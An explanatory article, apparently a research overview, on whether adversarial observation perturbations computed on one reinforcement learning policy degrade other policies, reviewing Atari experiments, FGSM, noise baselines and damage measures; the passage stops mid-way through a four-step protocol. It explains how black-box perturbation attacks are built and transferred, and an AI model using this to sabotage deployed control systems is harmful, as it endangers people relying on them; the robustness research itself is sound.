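# Do observation perturbations transfer between reinforcement learning policies? Evidence across training runs, network architectures and learning algorithms

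## What does it mean for a perturbation to transfer from one policy to another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is the trained neural network that chooses an action based on each observation.

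Like other neural networks, a competent reinforcement learning policy can act badly after a small change to its observation, sometimes one too small for a person to notice. The easiest way to find such a change is to compute it from the policy's weights, which outsiders usually don't have. They may still be able to train their own policy for the same task, compute the change on that one, and apply it to the policy they cannot inspect. If the change transfers, meaning that it makes the second policy act badly too, keeping a network secret protects it less than its owner might hope. Transfer would also suggest that separately trained policies respond to their inputs in similar ways.

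### Pong as a reinforcement learning problem

Pong is a video game version of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the game ends when one side has 21 points. The return is the total reward over an episode, which here is one game, so it ranges from −21 to +21.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the input format that later Atari experiments largely kept. They converted the console's 210 × 160 colour screen to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels. They gave the network the last four of these frames because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each observation is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. The policy chooses one joystick action for each observation,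 and the game repeats that action for a few frames before the next choice. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this end-to-end learning because the network learns to choose actions from raw pixels without hand-crafted features.

### How the algorithms arrive at a policy

The network from the 2013 paper, the deep Q-network or DQN, does not output an action. It outputs one number for each possible action. This number, the Q-value, estimates the return that the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a on observation s, receives reward r and then observes s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

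r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next and γ is a discount factor a little below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. The trained policy simply takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training the agent sometimes takes a random action instead, in order to explore. It also stores its experience in a replay memory (the latest million frames, in the 2013 experiments) and learns from random samples of it.

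A3C, TRPO and PPO learn the probabilities of actions directly. For a game like Pong their networks end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The basic update moves the network's weights in the direction

∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a on observation s, and A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent could have expected. Actions that turned out well become more likely.

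The three algorithms differ mostly in how they keep this update stable. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and trains a second output to estimate how good the current state is. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the action probabilities. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which gets a similar effect with less computation. Once an update has shifted an action's probability by more than a set proportion (20% in the paper's best setting), shifting it further does not improve the training objective.

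DQN does not extend easily to tasks with continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, because it would have to search for the highest-valued action at every step. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) avoids this search with DDPG, which trains one network to estimate action values and another to output an action with a high estimated value. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed SAC, which also learns both a policy and action values, but its policy is random by design and training rewards that randomness.

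The families also learn from different experience. TRPO, PPO and A3C continually need new samples from the current policy, as Haarnoja and colleagues point out, while DQN, DDPG and SAC reuse old ones.

### Changing the observation and nothing else

An observation perturbation changes what the policy receives without changing the environment itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define this formally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the true state s with ν(s), the policy acts on ν(s), and the environment moves on from s. In their example, a car with an error in its GPS reading steers by the wrong position and hits a wall. Similarly, altering the frames that a Pong policy receives does not itself change the ball's course.

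A perturbation can therefore do harm only by changing the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's loss in expected return is at most a constant times the largest shift in its action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. This bound is too loose to usefully predict a Pong score, since with γ = 0.99 the constant is about 20,000 times the largest single reward. But it does imply that a perturbation that leaves the action probabilities unchanged does not reduce the expected return.

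Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could just blank the screen. This limit is the budget, ε, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) set the limits at ε for ℓ∞, ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1, which are the sizes, in each norm, of a perturbation that changes all d input values by ε.

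For Pong, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.001, the limits are 0.001 for ℓ∞, 0.168 for ℓ2 and about 28 for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004), so saving the frame in that format removes it. The ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few values, such as turning 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white.

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) uses a different convention, capping the ℓ2 norm at ε itself, without the factor √d. One of its Pong examples has an ℓ2 budget of 2.4, which equals about 0.014 on the scale of Huang and colleagues, so the 2.4 is not directly comparable with 0.001.

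### Computing the perturbation

Most of the early experiments used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. The derivation starts from a linear function g(x) = w · x. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the output by

w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

If each ηᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the term wᵢηᵢ is greatest when ηᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The total change is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if the n weights have average magnitude m. Because the terms don't cancel, this total grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε.

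Random noise does not add up like this, because its terms mostly cancel. Its expected effect on the output is zero, and if the weights all have the same magnitude and the noise adds or subtracts ε at random, its typical effect is εm√n. For a Pong observation √n is 168, so in the linear case a well-aimed perturbation moves the output 168 times as far as noise of the same ℓ∞ size typically does. The ratio will not hold exactly for real networks, which are not linear, but it explains why noise is the natural baseline for an attack.

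For a deep network, FGSM pretends that the function is linear close to the current input. Let J be a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is wrong. Near x,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ(x),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (not the weights, as in training). The gradient plays the part of w, and the best perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x)).

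Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass through the network. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the perturbation is the gradient scaled to the permitted length. Under an ℓ1 constraint, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the inputs where the gradient is largest. In a Pong frame shown by Huang and colleagues, the ℓ1 perturbation amounted to drawing a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

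A classifier's loss compares its output with the correct label, but a Pong frame has no label. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the trained policy is good at the game and treat its most probable action, a*, as the correct label. The loss is then −log π(a* | x), so any perturbation that raises the loss makes a* less likely.

DQN needs one more adjustment. Its policy puts all the weight on the action with the highest Q-value, and a minute change to the input nearly always leaves that choice as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the purpose of the attack, they pass the Q-values through a softmax,

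p(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and use −log p(a*) as the loss. Working out the gradient gives Σ p(a) ∇ₓQ(x, a) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*). The perturbation thus lowers the value of the preferred action relative to the average of all of them. When the DQN policy actually plays, it still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

FGSM makes the preferred action less likely on one observation, without taking the return into account. Whether the agent loses a point as a result depends on the timing. In Pong, the choice of action is critical while the ball approaches the paddle but, as Inkawhich and colleagues note, does not matter at some other times. A perturbation can therefore change many actions without reducing the return much.

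### Source and target

An attacker computes a perturbation on the source policy and applies it to the observations of the target policy. If the two are the same policy, the attack is white-box and the perturbation does not need to transfer. If they differ, the attacker intercepts each of the target's observations and runs it through the source. The attacker takes the source's most probable action as the label, computes the gradient using only the source's weights, and adds the resulting perturbation to the observation before the target acts on it.

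Transfer is the harm that a perturbation made for one policy does to another, beyond the harm from random noise of the same size. The comparison with noise is needed because a policy that collapses under any disturbance will also collapse under a perturbation from an unrelated network.

The source and target policies can differ in training run, architecture or algorithm. A training run is one execution of the training process from one random seed, which fixes the initial weights and influences the experience the agent gathers. The architecture is the number, type and size of the network's layers. Policies with different architectures or algorithms also come from different training runs, so isolating the effect of the algorithm, for instance, requires comparing a DQN-to-A3C attack with an attack between two A3C policies trained from different seeds.

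Huang and colleagues tested two of these differences. In what they call transferability across policies, the attacker knows the target's algorithm, settings and architecture but not its initial weights. In transferability across algorithms, the attacker does not know the algorithm or its settings either. They used the same network architecture for all three algorithms, so their experiments provide little evidence about transfer between architectures.

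### Why transfer was not a foregone conclusion

The idea came from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other, then computed perturbations on each network and tested them on the other two. With the perturbations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the target network's error rate was 96% to 98% if it had trained on the same half as the source network, and 22% to 50% if it had not. Gaussian noise of that size produced error rates under 3%. At their original size, around 0.06, the perturbations produced error rates of only 5% to 26% on other networks, and sharing training data had a less consistent effect. According to *Defense Against the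 Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of this research, perturbed inputs often transfer even between support vector machines and decision trees, two very different learning methods.

Those digit results are encouraging for transfer between policies, but they also give reason for caution. Perturbations transferred much less well between classifiers trained on different data, even though both training sets were halves of one collection of digits. A classifier learns from a fixed dataset, whereas, as Inkawhich and colleagues stress, what an agent observes next depends on what it has just done. The 2013 DQN paper gives the example of an agent whose best-looking action is to move left. Samples from the left-hand side then dominate its training, and if the best-looking action switches to the right, the samples switch too. Replay memory reduces this effect by mixing in older experience, but that experience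 also comes from the agent's own actions.

Two agents that start from different seeds may end up visiting different parts of the same game. Huang and colleagues raised this possibility before running their experiments. They reasoned that policies for the same task could extract quite different features from the screen, and that a perturbation aimed at one set of features might then have no effect on a policy that relies on another.

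There is some direct evidence that agents do come to visit different states. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compares agents trained with several algorithms on 55 Atari games, using nearly the same network throughout. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained with A2C (a synchronous version of A3C) visited much the same states as agents trained with an evolutionary method, and both used the same mediocre strategy. Agents trained with Ape-X, a stronger relative of DQN, visited a distinct part of the game. The researchers also trained image classifiers to identify the algorithm from the states its agents visited. In Seaquest, the classifiers most often confused A2C with the evolutionary methods, and the pattern was similar across a sample of 13 games. These results cover only the states finished agents visit, not all those they met during training. Still, they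 support the concern that a source and a target may have seen different states, particularly if they come from different algorithm families.

But any two good Pong policies have to follow the same ball and move the same paddle, which must limit how different they can be. It was unclear in advance which consideration would matter more. Huang and colleagues tested transfer on four Atari games and found that perturbations made for one policy also lowered the scores of others, though less across algorithms than across training runs.

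## What did the first Atari experiments find?

In early 2017, Huang and colleagues tested how well perturbations transfer between policies that differ in random seed or in learning algorithm. A slightly earlier study by Behzadan and Munir had reported transfer between DQN models, but as part of an attack that disrupts an agent's training. Huang and colleagues instead altered the observations of policies that had finished training. Kos and Song independently studied the same kind of attack in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), submitted to the same workshop, but they attacked only A3C policies playing Pong and did not test transfer.

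### Games and policies

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang's group chose them for variety. For instance, Pong has one ball and one opponent, while Chopper Command and Space Invaders have multiple enemies.

Scoring scales also differ widely between the games, which affects how to interpret a fall in return. Mnih and colleagues report that random play averages −20.4 in Pong, 110 in Seaquest and 179 in Space Invaders. For Chopper Command, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which describes a faster implementation of DQN, lists 811 for random play and 6,687 for the standard DQN. A policy reduced to random play would therefore keep about an eighth of the standard DQN's return in Chopper Command but lose nearly every point in Pong.

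For each game, Huang and colleagues trained policies with DQN, A3C and TRPO, using five random initialisations per algorithm. All of the policies used the preprocessing and small network from the 2013 DQN paper, and repeated each action for four frames, as in that paper. The network has a convolutional layer with 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, a second with 32 filters of 4 × 4, and a fully connected layer of 256 units before the output.

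They used at most three of the five policies for each game and algorithm, keeping only those that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. This selection suits the attack they used, since a source policy that plays badly would supply poor labels for FGSM. But it also means that the results describe transfer between successful policies only. A weak source policy, which an attacker with little computing power might end up with, could do worse.

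### The two transfer conditions

Huang's group compared white-box attacks with transfer across policies (same algorithm, different random initialisation) and transfer across algorithms. In both transfer settings, the attacker can train in the same simulator as the target.

The researchers tested every available source-target pair under all three norms and at several budgets. A game with three qualifying policies for each of the three algorithms has nine policies and therefore 81 ordered pairs, which divide as follows.

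| Condition | What the attacker lacks | Pairs per game, at most |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Nothing | 9 |
| Across policies | The target's weights | 18 |
| Across algorithms | The target's weights, algorithm and training settings | 54 |

The experiment was smaller than these counts suggest. The 54 pairs across algorithms reuse the same nine networks, so they amount to far fewer than 54 independent tests. For each algorithm in each game, the across-policies condition has at most six pairs, drawn from three training runs.

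Some combinations of game and algorithm had fewer policies. In Seaquest only one A3C policy met the requirement, so no other A3C policy could supply perturbations for the across-policies condition, and that condition is empty. DQN and TRPO policies could still supply them for the across-algorithms condition. Huang and colleagues mention this case as an example and do not list the others, so it is unclear how many of the twelve combinations had a full set of policies.

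Each result is the undiscounted return averaged over ten episodes of the target policy. Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation between games but not between training runs, because all ten episodes use a policy from the same run.

### What white-box attacks did

Huang and colleagues report that relatively small white-box perturbations significantly reduced performance in every game and for every algorithm they tested. In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more.

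"Half" is ambiguous in Pong, where returns can be negative. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* lists the standard DQN score as 18.9, and random play scores −20.7. Half of 18.9 is about 9.5, still a comfortable win, but the midpoint between 18.9 and −20.7 is about −1, a narrow loss. Huang's group do not specify which scale they mean, and the difference is large enough that the 50% figure from one game should not be applied to another.

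At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered returns the most. This was partly to be expected, because its limit allowed a wider range of perturbations. For an input with d values, the limits were ε on the change to any single value (ℓ∞), ε√d on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and εd on its ℓ1 size. Any perturbation that satisfies the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the ℓ2 limit, and any that satisfies the ℓ2 limit also satisfies the ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 attacker could therefore make every change available to the other two and many more, such as turning a few black pixels white. The result shows that sparse changes were more dangerous than spread-out changes under these unequal limits, not that they are more dangerous in general.

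In the white-box tests, DQN policies were also more susceptible than A3C and TRPO policies, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The paper does not list Chopper Command among these games.

This comparison does not establish that learning action values makes a policy fragile, because the algorithms also differed in other ways. TRPO ran for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and A3C for 200 iterations of a million, so each had 200 million steps of experience. DQN trained for two days in epochs of 100,000 steps, but the paper does not give the number of epochs. The optimised standard DQN in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* needed about 25 hours for 50 million steps on a desktop computer. At that speed, two days would provide about 96 million steps, less than half of what the other two algorithms had. The actual number depends on the hardware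 and code, but the policies may well have differed in how much experience they were trained on.

The algorithms also turn network outputs into actions differently. A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest value, so when two values are close, a slight change can switch its choice. The A3C and TRPO policies are stochastic, so the same change may only make the preferred action somewhat less likely. This could explain some of DQN's weakness even if the networks had all learned the same features.

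In later experiments, DQN was not always the most vulnerable algorithm. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), Qu, Sun and colleagues altered a few pixels per frame in policies' observations. In Space Invaders, an A2C policy's score fell faster than a DQN policy's, although the A2C policy scored higher without an attack. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) compares DQN, PPO and A2C on one architecture in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At ε = 0.01, every attack ruined every policy except PPO in Freeway. The greater susceptibility of DQN in 2017 is best treated as a result about the particular policies and attacks tested, not as a ranking of algorithms.

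For transfer, this mainly means that results should not be compared across target policies. If a perturbation from an A3C policy degrades a DQN policy's performance more than a DQN perturbation degrades an A3C policy's, the DQN policy may simply be more vulnerable to perturbations in general.

### What transferred

Overall, white-box attacks lowered returns the most, followed by perturbations from another policy trained with the same algorithm, then perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues write that the attack becomes less effective the less the adversary knows about the target.

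Even in the weakest condition, where perturbations came from another algorithm, they significantly decreased the target's return in most games, particularly at larger budgets. This addresses, at least for these policies, the concern that two agents trained on the same game might rely on features too different for perturbations to transfer.

The size of these effects is harder to establish than their ranking. The transfer results appear as plots of average return against ε, one set for each target algorithm, without a table. The text omits which games showed weak transfer across algorithms, the budget at which that transfer became strong, and the fraction of white-box damage that carried over to another policy. Without those details, a reader cannot quantify the difference between transfer across policies and transfer across algorithms, or tell whether it was similar in all four games.

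What is known game by game is therefore uneven:

- Pong is one of the three games in which DQN was notably weak against ℓ∞ attacks.
- Seaquest shares that weakness of DQN, but has the gap for A3C, so the full ordering of the three conditions cannot hold there for all three algorithms.
- Space Invaders also shows the weakness of DQN, and is the game in which Qu's group later found A2C falling faster under a different kind of attack.
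- Chopper Command supports the general finding that all of the algorithms are vulnerable, without being singled out for any difference between them.

The ordering of the curves shows that the direction of a perturbation mattered as well as its size, and that some of its effectiveness was lost in transfer from one policy to another. Each set of plots keeps the target algorithm fixed and varies the source of the perturbation, with the same size limit at each point on the horizontal axis. If any change of size ε did the same damage to the target, the three curves would coincide, but they generally did not.

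But this argument does not show that perturbations from another algorithm kept any of their aim. They could have lowered the return merely by acting as noise, and the ordering would have been the same. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show that even the smallest of the three effects was greater than the effect of a random perturbation.

### The ℓ1 exception

ℓ1 perturbations were the one major exception to this ordering. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they were nearly as effective when transferred across algorithms as in a white-box attack.

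One explanation is that the perturbation resembled something in the game. The ℓ1 attack concentrates its budget on the pixels the source policy is most sensitive to, and in the Pong example this produced a false ball. Any competent Pong policy has to respond to the ball, whichever algorithm trained it, so a convincing false ball could mislead all of them. A faint pattern over the whole screen doesn't resemble anything in the game, and its effect may depend more on the details of one network.

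Another explanation is that the ℓ1 budget was larger than the attack needed. As computed earlier, ε = 0.001 allows the attacker to turn 28 input values from black to white, or seven in each of the four frames. Qu and colleagues later attacked policies trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (a relative of A2C that uses a different method for updating the weights), all on the same network architecture. On most of their six games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the policies almost completely. In Breakout, changing a single pixel cut the scores of the policies from all four algorithms by more than half.

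Qu's group searched for the best pixels separately for each target, by querying it repeatedly, so those results are not evidence of transfer. They do suggest that changing seven pixels per frame could be enough to push some policies close to their lowest possible score. Once a white-box attack has reduced the score to that minimum, it can do no further damage, and a less precise attack can match it. Equal scores at that point do not show that the two attacks are equally good. A test at smaller ℓ1 budgets, where the white-box attack leaves some of the return intact, would distinguish this explanation from the first one.

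The 2017 results are compatible with either explanation. If sparse perturbations transfer because policies respond to false objects in the same way, an attacker can expect them to transfer even when the budget is small. If they had an advantage only because the budget was large, that advantage should disappear as the budget shrinks.

### What the experiments kept the same

An attacker in the across-algorithms condition is assumed to know neither the target's algorithm nor its training settings. But the source and target policies had the same architecture and input format, and had trained in the same simulator. A real attacker might also have to guess the architecture, and the experiments cannot show how much a wrong guess would reduce transfer. They show that perturbations can transfer between algorithms when the policies share an architecture, but not that perturbations transfer between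 any two policies trained for the same task. Huang and colleagues come close to making that broader claim in their introduction.

Holding the architecture constant was nonetheless a good choice. If the A3C policies had used a different network from the DQN policies, nobody could have told whether the network or the algorithm weakened the transfer. But other things did change along with the algorithm. The DQN and A3C implementations came from two outside sources, while the TRPO implementation was a modified version of the group's own framework. Each algorithm also had its own settings and may have had a different amount of experience. The drop from "across policies" to "across algorithms" is the combined effect of all these differences.

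The plots also average over source algorithms that might behave differently. A3C and TRPO belong to the same algorithm family, so a TRPO perturbation might suit an A3C target better than a DQN perturbation would. But the plots for A3C targets combine both sources into a single category for transfer across algorithms, and the plots for other targets combine their sources in the same way. The experiments therefore show that perturbations transfer less well when the algorithm changes, but not whether the drop is larger between algorithm families than within one. Testing possible reasons for a difference between families would require separate results for each source.

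*ARB4WM* (2026) suggests that such an average can hide differences between source agents. It tested transfer between agents of the Dreamer type, which learn a model of their environment and use its predictions in training, on a task of moving a simulated arm to a target. The benchmark's measure, Transfer Drop, is 1 minus the normalised area under the curve of score against perturbation budget, for ε from 0 to 0.16. A value of 0 means a perfect score at every budget, and 1 means a score of zero throughout. Perturbations from one variant, Dreamer-InfoNCE, produced an average drop of 0.76 to 0.77 on the three other agents, whereas those from the basic Dreamer agent produced 0.55 to 0.56. The drop therefore differed by about 0.2 between the two sources but hardly varied with the target.

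These are related agents on a single task, and part of the drop may reflect imperfect scores without any attack, so the figures are not direct evidence about DQN and A3C. Still, averaging over sources would have hidden the most noticeable pattern in the data, and it could also have hidden a pattern in the 2017 curves.

The *ARB4WM* attacks also took several gradient steps, whereas Huang and colleagues took only one. They chose FGSM because it requires little computation, and accepted that this might lower the success rate. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with or without the target's weights, but do not reliably show the size of the gap between those two cases. Further steps would fit the perturbation more closely to the source policy, which might make it more effective against the target or might exploit peculiarities that the target does not share.

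### The missing comparison with noise

The most important omission from the 2017 experiments is a comparison with random perturbations of the same size. Without it, we can't tell how much of the harm random noise would have caused anyway.

For the ℓ∞ attacks this is probably less serious than it sounds. Kos and Song found that uniform noise of up to 0.02 had little effect on their A3C policy in Pong, and *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports no significant drop from noise at budgets of up to 0.01. Huang's group often halved the return with a white-box attack at a tenth of that 0.01 budget. However, Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise alone significantly harmed their Atari agents, so we cannot assume that every policy tolerates it.

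The omission matters more for the ℓ1 attacks. These change a few pixels by large amounts, so a suitable control would change the same number of pixels by the same amounts at random positions, rather than spread noise thinly over the whole screen. In a game with a mostly plain background, a stray bright dot might lower a policy's score wherever it appears. White-box and transferred ℓ1 perturbations would then do similar damage for a reason that has little to do with transfer, and the most striking result of the 2017 experiments would need a different interpretation.

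A noise comparison is easy to run because it requires no gradients and no second policy. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) includes one in tests of robot policies trained by behaviour cloning, which copies demonstrations instead of learning from reward. These policies, too, shared part of their architecture, an image encoder called ResNet-18. The study applied perturbations made for one learning algorithm to policies trained with others, and compared them with a baseline of uniform random noise within the same limits. In the simplest task, lifting an object, the transferred perturbations caused only relatively small drops in success. Because those policies did not learn by reinforcement, the result cannot replace the missing Atari baseline, but it does show that strong transfer between algorithms is not guaranteed even when the networks share a component.

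## How much of the damage is transfer and how much is noise?

Random noise of the same size would also cause some of the harm that a transferred perturbation does. Measuring that share requires a noise test on the same target policy and a measure of harm. Huang and colleagues did not measure it. The choice of measure matters because, in one study, crafted perturbations were better than noise at changing actions but not at lowering scores.

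### Counting changed actions

One option is to count how often the perturbation changes the target's action. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses the term "fooling rate" for the share of perturbed inputs on which this happens. Estimating it takes few games because each one supplies hundreds of observations or more, but a changed action is not necessarily harmful.

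Some changes of action have no effect on the game. Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays put. A perturbation that replaces one "up" action with the other still counts towards the fooling rate.

The damage also depends on which frames are perturbed. Kos and Song attacked an A3C policy in Pong with FGSM at ε = 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, did little damage. The attack was very effective when they instead perturbed only the frames in which the policy's estimate of future reward was high, about 120 per episode. The estimate tends to be high shortly before the policy wins a point.

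A changed action may even help. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, points out that reinforcement learning provides no correct label for each state, so there is no guarantee that the new action is worse than the old one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task such as an Atari game.)

Once a perturbation has changed one action, the policy reaches different states than it would in a clean game. Its later actions may differ from those in the clean game only because the states differ. Korkmaz therefore records, for every state of the perturbed game, both the action the policy took and the action it would have chosen there without the perturbation.

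### Return and impact

The drop in return avoids most of these problems because it counts only changes that reduce reward, but it depends on how well the policy played before the attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for such attacks, plots return against budget and divides the area under the curve by the area for the unattacked policy, so a value of 1 means no harm. In a spacecraft landing task, its PPO policy scored 1.28 under FGSM and 1.43 under a multi-step attack, so the attacks apparently improved it. The policy was weak, with a best average reward of 122.5 in training against 273.4 for DQN. Mohan and colleagues suggest that small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise, but they do not count this as robustness.

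In their highway driving task, the PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every input filter they tested as a defence, including two that reduced a SAC policy to between 0.15 and 0.32. Perhaps the PPO policy had learned to do much the same thing whatever it observed. If so, no perturbation could harm it, and testing transfer on it would be pointless.

Raw drops in return are also hard to compare between games, since a loss of 20 points is a disaster in Pong and trivial in Chopper Command. Korkmaz puts them on a common scale:

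impact = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − worst score).

The clean score is what the policy earns without interference, and the worst score is what the agent earns if it chooses the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means the perturbation did no harm, and an impact of 1 means the agent did as badly as it could. A perturbation that helps has a negative impact. Unlike a percentage of the clean score, this measure also works when scores can be negative.

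An impact of 1 corresponds to a score below that of random play, by an amount that depends on the game. In Pong the two scores are nearly the same, but in Chopper Command random play earns about an eighth of the standard DQN's score. If the lowest possible score in Chopper Command is 0, a policy with an impact of 0.88 scores no better than random play.

### When noise alone does the damage

In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and found that small uniform noise significantly reduced the scores of agents trained in the ordinary way. They attributed this to the training data. Atari frames have none of the grain, occlusion or lighting changes found in natural images, so a network that has seen only clean frames may overfit to them.

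Inkawhich's group trained a second set of agents with uniform noise added to their observations, so that this fragility would not be mistaken for transfer, and ran all their attacks on these hardened agents. The hardened agents played about as well as ordinary ones on clean frames. For each game, the researchers tested five budgets and averaged the score over ten episodes. They also marked the score of a random-guess policy on each plot. They used perturbations from a surrogate, an agent that the attacker trains in the target's own environment, as an upper bound for their weaker attacks.

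This design makes it much more likely that the direction of the perturbation caused the damage. However, the results apply to hardened agents, which may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Kos and Song found that retraining a Pong policy on random noise also made it resistant to some FGSM perturbations. If the same happened here, the experiments understate how much transferred perturbations harm ordinary agents.

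In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) compared attacks on ordinary agents directly with noise. Their attacker can watch the target agent play but cannot train in its environment. They trained a network on 500 recorded episodes to predict the agent's next action from its recent observations and actions. The predictions were right 97% of the time in Pong, 86% in Space Invaders and 93% in Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. They computed FGSM and multi-step perturbations on this network, applied them to the real agent, and compared the results with those of Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size over 20 runs.

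Noise lowered the scores about as much as the crafted perturbations did. The size needed to make the agent fail depended far more on the game than on the method. An ℓ2 norm of 0.8 was enough in Pong, whereas Space Invaders needed at least 4.0. In Cartpole, Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the target changed its action, a rate they call "transferability". The crafted perturbations changed the action more often than noise did for all three algorithms they tested (DQN, A2C and Rainbow, an improved DQN). By that definition the perturbations transferred better than noise, but they hardly transferred at all by the stricter standard of doing more harm than noise. Zhao and colleagues concluded that earlier work had a serious methodological flaw and should have used random noise as the baseline.

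Zhao and colleagues were right to compare against noise, but their result does not show that transferred perturbations generally do no more damage than noise. Cartpole is a poor test of this because its observation has only four values. In the linear case described earlier, a well-aimed perturbation to an observation with n values moves the output √n times as far as noise typically does, which is a factor of 2 for Cartpole and 84 for a single 84 × 84 frame. Observation size does not explain the Atari results, but those perturbations were crafted on a network trained to imitate the agent, not on another policy for the game. That network had seen only the agent's normal play, and Zhao and colleagues observed that their attacks weakened as they continued, perhaps because the agent had by then reached states unlike any in the recordings. The scores also varied widely between runs, which could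 hide a moderate difference between noise and the crafted perturbations.

The targets may have been unusually fragile. Spread evenly over one frame, an ℓ2 norm of 0.8 is a change of about 0.0095 per pixel. Kos and Song's A3C policy tolerated uniform noise of up to 0.02, which has a slightly larger typical size of 0.012. Noise had to reach 0.05 before it severely harmed that policy, whereas FGSM succeeded at 0.001 to 0.005. The two experiments used different algorithms and frame sizes, so the disagreement has several possible explanations. Noise tolerance evidently differs between Pong policies, so it has to be measured for each one.

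The behaviour-cloning experiments in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* show how much a noise baseline can change how a result is interpreted. In the study's headline figures, perturbations from other algorithms reduced success by up to 88% in lifting a cube, 99% in moving a can and 100% in fitting a square nut onto a rod. The table gives the success rates behind these figures. LSTM-GMM is a policy with a recurrent network, and vanilla BC is the simplest form of behaviour cloning.

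| Task | Target | No perturbation | Random noise | Strongest transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | LSTM-GMM | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Can | Vanilla BC | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

In the lifting task, noise alone accounts for 0.54 of the 0.84 that the policy lost, or nearly two thirds. In the can task, it accounts for about a twentieth. The losses of 88% in the lifting task and 99% in the can task are similar in size, but only the can task's loss is mostly due to transfer. This split is rough, because the 0.41 in the lifting task had a standard deviation of 0.36.

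### Korkmaz's protocol

Korkmaz dealt with noise differently, by making the perturbation so small that noise of the same size has almost no effect. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a size κ, measured in the ℓ2 norm, at which Gaussian noise has an insignificant effect on the score.
2. Take one random state from one episode and compute the direction v in which a very small change alters the policy's action.
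3. Scale v to length κ and add it to every observation of another episode, so that the policy receives s + κ · v/‖v‖₂ instead of s.
4. Calculate the impact, averaged over ten episodes.

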